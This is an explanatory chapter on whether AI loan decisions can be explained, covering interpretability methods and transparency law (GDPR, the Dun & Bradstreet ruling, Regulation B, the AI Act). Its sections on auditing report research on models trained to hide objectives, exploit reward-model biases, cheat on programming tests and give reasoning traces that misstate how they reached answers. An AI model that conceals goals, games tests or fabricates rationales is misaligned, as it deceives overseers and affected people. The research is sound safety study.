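The first term is the error in the estimate. The second pushes the network to use few features, and λ sets the weight of this term. A higher λ gives a description that is easier to read but less accurate. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest dictionary had 30 million features. In dictionaries of this kind, roughly a hundred features are active at each token.

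A researcher works out what a feature stands for by reading the passages of text that activate it most strongly. If they all mention missed payments, she might label it "arrears". This label is her interpretation and may be too broad or too narrow. One of the features that Lindsey and colleagues grouped under "Texas" responds to law and government in Texas, although the prompt they studied had nothing to do with law.

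### From features to a graph

The next step is to work out how the features affect one another and the output. Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLPs with the dictionary and study the resulting "replacement model", which is a fairly rough copy. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test prompts excluded those that the original got wrong or found very easy.

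Researchers can make the copy give exactly the same output as the original model on any one prompt. They do this by reusing the original's attention pattern and adding error terms equal to the difference between the dictionary's estimates and the real activations. The corrected copy may still arrive at that output in a different way.

Within the corrected copy, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

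A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

The influence of feature s on feature t is how active s is, multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. All the influences on t add up to its input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three features feed a feature for saying "refuse":

| Feature | Activation | Weight | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| No savings | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Steady job | 3 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

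The total is 1.7, and most of the push towards refusal comes from debt. An attribution graph is a diagram of all such influences, from the words of the prompt to the output. Unlike LIME's weights, these influences come from the computation on the real application. But they describe the corrected copy, whose error terms have no interpretation.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the parts that contribute least. The resulting graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20% less of the model's behaviour. The smaller graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so a researcher groups features with related meanings by hand.

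### Testing whether a feature is a cause

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The graph suggested that the model went from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. It also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

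To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated the "California" features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had merely accompanied the original answer, this swap should not have changed it to California's capital.

Some interventions are weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues explain that their method of intervening guarantees that some effects on other features will match the graph, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

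A medical example comes closer to a loan decision, because the model had to weigh several facts about a person. The researchers described a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, her symptoms and condition activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which led to the answer. Pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem.

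An examiner could in principle do the same with the refused application, suppressing "postcode" features to see whether the model then approves it, but changing the postcode on the form is far easier and would tell her much the same. Examining the internals is more useful when the model relies on something the form doesn't state. The prompt about the pregnant woman never mentioned preeclampsia, yet the model represented it and used it. A lender's model might likewise infer from an applicant's employer, first name and phrasing that she is an immigrant, and score her lower for it. No field on the form records that inference, so the examiner can't remove it there, but she might be able to find it among the model's features and suppress it.

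### What the model said about 36 + 59

Lindsey and colleagues also examined how the model adds 36 and 59. The graph showed two paths running side by side:

- **The rough path.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- **The exact path.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

The rough path's estimate of 92 is slightly below the answer, 95, but it doesn't need to be exact. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together are enough to determine the answer.

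When they then asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before, with no sign that the model had carried anything. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that its explanations do not draw on.

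This explanation would pass almost any check that doesn't involve the internals. The arithmetic is correct, and a teacher would accept it. It describes a good way to add 36 and 59, but not the way the model did it. The letter to the refused applicant could likewise give a reason the model didn't use, even if her debts are 60% of her income.

The feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" was also active in unexpected places, such as a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the end time of an observation, and an academic citation, where the year depended on the volume number. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model changed the citation's year from 1995 to 1998, as the arithmetic predicts. An account of one output can therefore reveal a mechanism that the model uses elsewhere, but finding out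 where requires many more examples.

### How often this works, and what it costs

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even those show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They judged subjectively what was satisfying and chose the prompts themselves, so the figure might be quite different for loan applications.

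Anthropic said that, in the same work, it took a few hours of human effort to understand the result for a prompt of only tens of words. A loan application with a credit file and lending criteria can run to thousands of words.

One step, sorting and labelling the features in a graph, has since become much less laborious. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that doing this by hand can take a researcher one to two hours per graph. They had a language model, GPT-5 mini, do it instead, at about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph and $0.60 for a graph with about 585 features. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, it found the intermediate state or country in 97. In two of the other three, it missed the relevant features, and in the third, the pruned graph contained none.

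The 97 can't be compared with Anthropic's quarter because the prompts were all of a kind that researchers already knew the method could handle, and the model was Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture the structure that researchers had already found by hand. Patel and colleagues also ran the process on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, had another language model pick the ten most interesting graphs, and judged two of them worth presenting. That is useful for research, where one good discovery can justify producing many dull graphs, but a lender that must give every applicant a reason can't limit itself to the cases that produce interesting graphs.

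Others have automated the work differently. *ADAG* (2026) traces the important components for a whole set of examples, then has a language model interpret them and check its interpretation. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by how they respond to a few purpose-written prompts. Their groups did better than random ones in 44,596 interventions that swapped one named thing for another, but the tests again used Gemma-2-2B and simple factual questions.

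### Looking for something the model hides

In the work described so far, researchers started with an output and looked for its cause. A safety reviewer often has a harder task, because she doesn't know which output to look at. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up an auditing game to test whether people could find a model's hidden objective without being told what it was.

Marks and colleagues trained a language model on documents about a fictional study that reported biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The reported biases included favouring chocolate in recipes, even where it was unsuitable. The researchers then trained the language model to exploit some of these biases and not to reveal them. It also began to exploit biases it had not been trained to exploit, and had apparently acquired a general aim of getting high scores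 from reward models.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. This was encouraging, but it doesn't show how much examining the internals contributed. The same work introduced a text-only method in which the investigator has the model write the user's side of the conversation. A model that has learned to withhold information when it answers as the assistant may include it when it writes as someone else.

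Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model's features, knowing what its objective was. They found a feature for the fictional biases that was active in all 100 short conversations. When they gave the model the same text without the conversation format, the feature was active in only one case. They also tested whether such features caused the behaviour. The model tended to add a verse about the poem it had just written, another supposed preference of reward models, and suppressing the features cut the probability of this from about 48% to 12%.

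The chocolate result was less clear, because the features for the biases contributed only weakly to the suggestion and most of the effect came from other features related to recipes. The model seems to have learned both a general aim and a simple habit of recommending chocolate, which would look the same to someone who can't see its internals.

#### Comparisons with text-only methods

Later tests compared the tools directly, and text-only methods did better. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, gave advice suited to a woman but claimed to have no information about the user's gender. A small language model acting as an auditor then had to guess the secret using different tools.

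Tools that read the model's internals consistently helped. When the model denied knowing the user's gender, some of its activations clearly indicated "female". But the most effective methods in all three experiments used only text, in particular writing the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and letting the model continue.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger comparison with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or loyalty to Russia's interests, and had been trained not to admit it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

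| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and unformatted text for the model to continue, with a second AI writing many such texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, and having the model write the user's turn, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Chat, and writing the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Chat, and altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

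The tools that read or altered internals helped with some models. They raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training in secrecy. On models with the stronger training in secrecy, they made the investigator slightly worse on average.

Auditors would recognize some of the failures. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse dictionary correctly turned up features for the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and never found the cheating. Models altered to be more honest often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these. A bank examiner who altered the lender's model in this way might get a false confession to discrimination.

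The comparison is weaker evidence against examining internals than the table suggests. Without a second AI to write prompts, the same text-only methods did no better than ordinary chat, so much of their advantage came from the second AI. The investigator was a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable ones may make better use of their tools. All the hidden behaviours also came from narrow extra training, which may make them easier to find than a fault that developed gradually. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game, about models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities, in which text-only access was not enough, though this doesn't mean that access to the internals would have been.

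Some "text-only" methods also require access that a supplier may not offer ordinary customers, such as the ability to write the start of the model's answer or to have the model write the user's turn. The lender might therefore need its supplier's cooperation even for methods that don't examine the model's internals.

### Checking a reasoning trace against the activations

Reviewers can also use internals to check a trace already in the lender's records. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a problem in which the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. They told the model that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model's trace gave the cosine as 0.8 and the answer as 4, as if it had calculated the cosine first. The graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested answer by 5 to get the cosine it needed. When the researchers suggested other answers,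 the trace consistently ended at those instead.

The hint test can show that a hint changed an answer. The graph also shows how the hint entered the reasoning and which step the model made up to fit it. The method takes the attention pattern as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to the hint. Lindsey and colleagues also knew roughly what they were looking for, whereas an examiner who opens one of a million stored traces doesn't.

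A cheaper check doesn't try to identify any features and only measures how much the answer depends on the trace. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, propose this procedure:

1. Run the model on a question with its trace, and note the probability of a reference answer.
2. Run it on the same question without the trace, and keep the activations.
3. Repeat the first run, but at one layer replace the activations at the words of the trace with those from the second run. Measure how far the log-probability of the answer falls. Call this D_trace.
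4. Do the same at an equal number of randomly chosen positions outside the trace. Call this fall D_control.

The score for that layer, which they call the CoT Mediation Index, is:

CMI = max(0, D_trace − D_control) / (D_trace + D_control)

If overwriting the trace lowers the log-probability by 1.2 and overwriting other words lowers it by 0.3, the score is (1.2 − 0.3) / (1.2 + 0.3) = 0.6. A score near 1 means the answer depended much more on the trace than on other text. If both falls are tiny, the score is set to zero because the ratio would mostly reflect noise.

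They tested small open models on general-knowledge questions that take several steps to answer. Averaged over all layers, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which was trained in reasoning, scored 0.082. Phi-4, which is nearly four times as large but lacks that training, scored 0.0065, and Qwen3-4B scored zero. An average over 30 or 40 layers will be low even if the trace matters a great deal in two or three of them, so the differences between scores are more informative than their absolute values. Scores also tended to be higher for school mathematics problems with many steps than for easy ones. This fits the argument that a model needs its trace only when a task is too long to complete without one.

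These results are preliminary. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues plot comparisons based on 20 questions per model. Their summary also gives identical figures in every column for two unrelated models, phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, which looks like a copying error.

A score of zero doesn't prove that the model did not use its trace. The model may have read the trace in an early layer and moved the information it used to other positions, which overwriting the trace in a later layer doesn't affect. A high score shows only that the answer depended on the activations at the trace's words. The experiments with filler text suggest that this isn't the same as depending on what the words mean.

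The lender's supplier could run this check on the stored trace of the refused applicant. If overwriting "debt is 60% of income" hardly affected the probability of "refuse" at any layer, the lender should hesitate to give her that sentence as the reason. If it had a large effect, the lender would have better grounds for giving it, though her postcode might still have caused the model to write it.

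### Explanations that need checking themselves

Interpretability results can be wrong, and it can take years for anyone to notice. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for their results to be compared. If a lender's expert and an applicant's expert disagreed in the same way, a court would probably have to rule before further research could resolve the disagreement.

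To find out which parts of a model matter, researchers often copy activations from one run into another, as in the check on traces above. Lan and colleagues point out that the ranking of the parts can depend on which second prompt the researcher chooses, and on whether she measures the effect in probabilities or in the raw scores from which the model calculates them. More than one account of the mechanism may also fit the same behaviour equally well. LIME has similar problems, so examining the internals doesn't remove them, but it does let researchers intervene, which can at least rule out some accounts.

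Lan and colleagues list checks that an auditor could ask for:

- Did the researchers test the explanation on new inputs, including ones designed to break it?
- Did they report failures as well as successes, on examples they had not picked by hand?
- Does the same method also "find" an explanation in a model with random weights?
- Did they intervene to show that the supposed cause has an effect?

A convincing label for a group of features does not show that the group affects the model's output. Patel and colleagues scored their groups partly by whether a language model could match the description of a group to one of its features. Their automatic groups did at least as well as human ones, but this measures how well the descriptions fit the groups. Patel and colleagues therefore also suppressed the groups for the intermediate state or country, which made the right answer less likely.

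Lan and colleagues want an open platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and failed experiments at any time, and good practice can gradually turn into guidelines for auditors. They stress that people should test and refine these guidelines before relying on them. A regulator who wanted to accept interpretability evidence today would have no settled standard for judging it.

#### Not finding the postcode

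A reviewer might hope to use the internals to show that the model did *not* use something. This is much harder than showing that it did. Suppose an expert draws the graph for the refused application and finds no feature to do with postcodes. The postcode could still have played a part in several ways:

- It could have changed what the model paid attention to, which the graph doesn't explain.
- Its effect could lie in the error terms, which nobody can interpret.
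- It could have worked through many weak connections that the expert removed to make the graph readable.
- The dictionary might have no feature for postcodes, or one that fails to respond in some cases where it should.
- Someone might have labelled the feature "London".

Even a perfect graph would cover only one application. An expert who finds that postcode features cause refusals has a strong result, because she can demonstrate the effect. If she finds nothing, the lender has learned fairly little, and testing the model on fifty thousand invented applications would give better evidence that postcodes don't matter.

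Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, propose building models to be readable from the start, using separate parts with few active units. Such models would keep a permanent record of the internal computation behind each decision. A regulator could then trace a decision to particular parts and check that they comply with anti-discrimination rules, and an insurer could assess the parts that matter for safety. The record would explain a decision as well as list its steps, because it would include the model's judgement. But they concede that such designs involve a trade-off with capability, that today's methods need a lot of resources and scale poorly, and that the tools and institutions for practical use don't yet exist at scale. They also warn of "explanation theater", in which a compelling story about the internals gives false confidence in a model's safety.

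### One refusal, or all of them

A model's internals are almost no help in establishing what steps the system took. Ordinary logs can show whether the lender fetched the right credit file or used current criteria, but internals can't. Internals are mainly useful for suggesting what to test when an examiner wants to know how the system would handle other inputs. If the examiner finds that a feature for foreign surnames is active whenever the model might refuse an application, they will know to test invented applications with different surnames, and the results will show how much the surname matters.

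Examining a model's internals can provide evidence that no other method does about why a particular input led to a particular output. It can show that the model didn't use the method it stated, even when that method is valid and gives the right answer, as with 36 + 59. It can also reveal an inference that appears nowhere on the form. When an intervention confirms such a finding, the reviewer has better evidence of the cause than a trace, a counterfactual or a LIME formula can give.

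That would not be enough to meet a rule requiring such an explanation for every output. At one to two hours per graph, a million refusals would take roughly 500 to 1,000 years of full-time work. Labelling the graphs automatically at $0.60 each would cost $600,000, which a large lender could afford, although the $0.60 figure comes from a much smaller model and excludes the cost of training the dictionary. But each graph explains only one token. If the model first writes a 2,000-word trace, the graph for "refuse" might show little more than that the trace already contained that decision. Explaining the trace as well would take over 2,000 graphs, or more than $1,200 per applicant.

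Reliability is a bigger obstacle than cost. If the method gives a satisfying account for only a quarter of prompts, a lender that had to explain every refusal this way would have no sound explanation for most applicants, and would be under pressure to send them something anyway. A lender that used the method only for disputed refusals and suspected faults could report that the analysis was inconclusive and rely on its records and tests instead.

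## What transparency law requires to be explained

A transparency obligation is a legal duty to give specified information about an AI system to users, affected people, authorities or the public. Several such duties could apply to the refused loan. The lender may have to explain its decision to the applicant, and the supplier of the system may have to give the lender enough information to use it properly. The company that trained the underlying language model may have to tell the public how it manages the risk of a catastrophe. Only the lender's duty to the applicant concerns why the model rejected her application.

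### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU's duty to explain single decisions comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. The preamble's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company can still make such decisions if they are needed for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with her explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let her give her view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

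The GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in its preamble, so lawyers disagreed about whether it gave anyone a right to one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the law, traces the argument back to 2017, when Goodman and Flaxman claimed that the right existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely ended the argument with its ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

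The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract for €10 a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to tell her how it had reached its assessment. The company challenged the order in court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her more, and lost in October 2019. The company had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", which the Austrian court considered too little for her to understand her score.

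The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, refused because it thought the company had already done enough, although the company had added nothing since it lost. CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert. The expert thought CK should receive at least the data the company had used about her, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

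The information given to CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information she had received was false and asked the Court of Justice what the company had to explain to her.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. The company must explain concisely and intelligibly the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. The Court based this largely on the right to contest a decision, which is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it.

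The Court then ruled that a company can't comply merely by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. So the lender would probably fail to comply if it sent the applicant only its process record. The seven entries are short enough to read, but they don't contain the principles by which the model weighed her debts.

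The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court offered it only as one possibility and didn't say which variations a company should report or who should choose them.

The Court rejected an Austrian law that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

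The ruling did not end CK's own dispute. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court still has to decide the case, and the ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue. When the Court ruled, more than five years had passed since the Austrian court first found in her favour.

### Applying the ruling to a language model

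The words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation. If the model's result depended on the applicant's postcode, a letter attributing it to her debts would not comply, however convincing it was. But the Court did not require Dun & Bradstreet to give CK the formula or the comparison scores that the expert wanted. It referred her to her right to see her actual credit profile, and told the company to explain why that profile differed from the result it had given her. If a false explanation fits everything an applicant knows, she still needs an authority or a court to uncover it.

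A company that scores people by a formula can state its principles if it is willing to, but a lender that uses a language model may be unable to. The lender can show the applicant the lending criteria in the prompt, but the model may have applied different ones. It could also change details of her application, run each version many times, and report the results. For example, it might find that lower debts usually led to an approval, while a different postcode made no difference. This is probably the lender's best answer, though the ruling leaves open whether it would be good enough.

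The lender can't avoid these rules by buying the score from an agency. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes an earlier ruling, *SCHUFA*, in which the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The agency that calculated the score then has to explain it, as Dun & Bradstreet had to when the phone operator refused CK.

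The new Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries must apply from 20 November 2026, also requires lenders to explain, on request, how they assessed an applicant's creditworthiness. The explanation must be clear and comprehensible, and must include the logic and risks of the automated processing, as well as its significance and effects on the decision. Górski points out that the directive applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, while Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on it. A lender that had a clerk review and sign each refusal might escape Article 22 but would still have to explain its assessment under the directive.

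The directive also limits what information lenders may consider. They must use relevant and accurate information about a person's income, expenses and other economic circumstances, to the extent the loan requires. According to the European Parliament's summary, social networks don't count as an external source for this purpose. A lender that broke the law, for example by counting an applicant's online friends against her, would therefore have a reason to give a vague explanation, because a truthful one could reveal the violation.

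### Are technical explanations any use to an applicant?

Górski doubts that explanations of the model will help the people these laws protect. He notes that several courts had required companies to disclose only aggregate weights, which show how much each factor counts across all cases. But a model might give income half the total weight overall and still reject a particular applicant because of her credit history. Telling her the weight for income would mislead her about why she was rejected.

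He thinks more disclosure would not solve this. Even if a lender handed over its source code, weights and training data, an ordinary applicant would not know what to do next. He cites experiments in which people were unsure how to interpret explanations from LIME, SHAP and a related method. Lawyers are used to facts, evidence and arguments, but these tools gave them passages of text with the important words highlighted. Tax lawyers also found technical explanations completely unlike anything they worked with.

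Górski argues that the law should require a justification instead. The lender would set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and connect them in an argument that the applicant and a supervisor could follow. He compares this to a court judgment, where we expect the judge to give legal reasons, not a record of her neurons or mood. A judge who relies on an expert can't simply say that the expert decided. Similarly, a lender should not be able to say only that the score was too low.

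This would give many applicants something more useful than a list of weights. But a language model can write a convincing justification for almost any refusal, including one it made because of the applicant's surname. Górski accepts that the reasons people give for a decision often differ from the factors that led to it. As with proof-carrying output, the difference matters little when a rule determines the result, but a good deal when the lender has discretion.

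The Court's phrase "actually applied" also makes it hard to replace an explanation with a justification. A lender would do better to give both a justification that the applicant can answer and test results showing that the stated reason affected the decision.

### Specific reasons in American credit law

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach the required score.

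According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "Debts too high for income" is enough if it is true.

The commentary also leaves lenders some choice about how to pick the main reasons from a scorecard. One acceptable method compares the applicant's points with the average for people who only just qualified. Another uses the average for all applicants. With invented figures, the two methods can give different answers:

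| Factor | Her points | Average for people who just qualified | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| Payment history | 25 | 35 | 38 |

Compared with people who barely qualified, she is 20 points short on debts and 10 on payment history, so debts are the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 5 points short on debts and 13 on payment history, so payment history is the main reason. Either reason would be acceptable, so lenders could choose among true explanations long before anyone used a language model to assess loans. A language model has no points to compare, so the lender must first estimate what mattered another way.

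In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules against many lenders, said that a lender can't excuse itself from giving specific reasons because its algorithm is too complex to understand. In a second circular in 2023, it added that a lender can't choose the nearest item on the Bureau's sample form if that item doesn't reflect the real reason. The Bureau withdrew much of its informal guidance, 67 documents in total, in May 2025. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted, so it applies whether or not a circular remains in force.

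### Explanations as far as technically feasible

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, counts loan screening among its high-impact uses of AI. Businesses that develop or offer systems for these uses must have a plan for explaining the results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data, but only as far as is technically feasible.

This qualification could matter a great deal for language models, because a Korean company might argue that nobody can yet state the criteria by which its model weighs an applicant's circumstances. In the EU, the Court of Justice has ruled that complexity does not excuse a failure to explain. The Korean approach is more realistic about what companies can do, but it requires the least from companies with the most opaque models. A regulator could reduce this problem by treating tests on altered applications as technically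 feasible, since a company can run them on any model it can query.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that India's data protection law entitles people to a summary of their data and of how a company processed it, but concludes that India has no equivalent of the EU's right to an explanation.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act regulates systems as well as decisions. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. In the loan case, these would be the supplier and the lender. Four articles are especially relevant to explanation:

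| Article | Who must comply | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its life |
| 13 | Provider | Make it transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep logs for at least six months |

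None of these articles gives the applicant an explanation. Górski leaves Articles 13 and 14 out of his analysis of consumers' rights because they mainly concern what the provider tells the deployer. The Act also lets financial institutions meet some of its requirements through the procedures they already follow under financial law.

Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output, which they can often do without knowing what caused it. For example, a provider might tell a lender that "refuse" indicates a high risk of default, that the system is wrong in 6% of cases, and that it is less reliable for self-employed people. This would help the lender decide when to trust the system, but it wouldn't explain a particular refusal. The provider's instructions must describe any features that help to explain outputs, but only "where applicable".

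The logging requirement is also general. Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it lists minimum entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A credit system could therefore comply with a log much less detailed than the lender's seven entries.

#### The new dates

These requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their role in regulated products. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the Omnibus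 entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date.

A credit system that its supplier lawfully puts on the market before the new date may stay outside the Act's high-risk rules for much longer, because they will apply only if its design later changes significantly. Until then, the supplier can keep selling copies of the same type and model. This gives suppliers a reason to release systems early and avoid changing their designs. If a credit system is built on a language model, replacing the model could bring the system under the rules if that counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

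#### Is Article 86 in force?

The Act also has its own right to an explanation. The official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* entitles an affected person to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most high-risk uses in Annex III, provided the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated.

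However, Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the GDPR right takes precedence. Górski thinks the Consumer Credit Directive does so for credit scoring. Either way, Article 86 would add little for a refused loan applicant. It could matter more to someone who is turned down for a job after a recruiter relies on an AI ranking, because a human made the final decision and there is no similar directive for recruitment.

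It is harder to determine when Article 86 starts to apply. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since then. But it gives rights only against deployers of *high-risk* systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The exemption for systems already on the market also refers to the whole regulation, which would include Article 86.

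Most likely, Article 86 is formally in force but has little or nothing to apply to until December 2027. But because Annex III already lists the relevant uses, a court could decide that people can rely on Article 86 before companies have to meet the technical requirements. Until this is settled, an applicant would be wiser to rely on the GDPR or the directive.

The European Commission also proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of the same wider package as the AI Omnibus, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. These amendments were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus took effect.

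### How bank supervisors deal with opaque models

Bank supervisors care about more than whether an applicant received the right reason, because a bank that doesn't understand a model may use it where it doesn't work and lose money. They therefore tend to treat explainability as part of model risk management, which covers how a bank develops, tests, approves and monitors its models.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, argue that supervisors may need to accept a trade-off and let a bank use a model with limited explainability if it performs better and the bank manages the risks properly. They are more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses. For these calculations, a supervisor could allow complex models only for certain risks, or set a minimum for the calculated capital.

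A capital floor can protect the bank from a model's errors without anyone explaining the model. Suppose a simple standard method gives a requirement of $100 million, and the supervisor sets the floor at 70% of that. If an opaque model produces a figure of $40 million, the bank must still hold $70 million, which limits the damage if the model is wrong. The refused applicant has no equally simple safeguard. The lender could cap how many people it refuses, but that would not tell her whether she should have been refused.

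American supervisors have also moved towards asking for reasons. The OCC's non-binding framework goes beyond a complete record by tying explainability to the adverse action notice.

Canada's banking supervisor takes a similar risk-based approach in Guideline E-23 on model risk, which comes into effect in May 2027. The guideline covers AI models, and the supervisor expects institutions to match their controls to the risk each model poses. A system that decides on loans would therefore need more scrutiny than one that sorts internal emails. This distributes effort sensibly, but supervisors and banks still have to work out how much explanation a high-risk model needs.

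### What frontier developers must disclose

American states have also begun to regulate frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 require safety frameworks, reports or audits, but they don't require developers to give a reason for each output.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

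A developer could comply with all of these requirements without being able to explain why its model refused a particular loan applicant. Laws about catastrophic risk do not need to require such explanations, because a good account of how a developer tests for dangerous behaviour, and how it responds when it finds some, is more useful for their purpose than millions of explanations of harmless outputs.

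These laws can still depend indirectly on explanations. Under SB 53, a reportable incident can include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers can only report deception they notice, so if they rely on reasoning traces to detect it and the traces become less revealing, reports could fall while the number of incidents stays the same. SB 53 doesn't specify a detection method.

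### When a process record is enough

A good process record would help with most of these duties, but it would fully satisfy only a few of them:

| Duty | What a process record would contribute |
|---|---|
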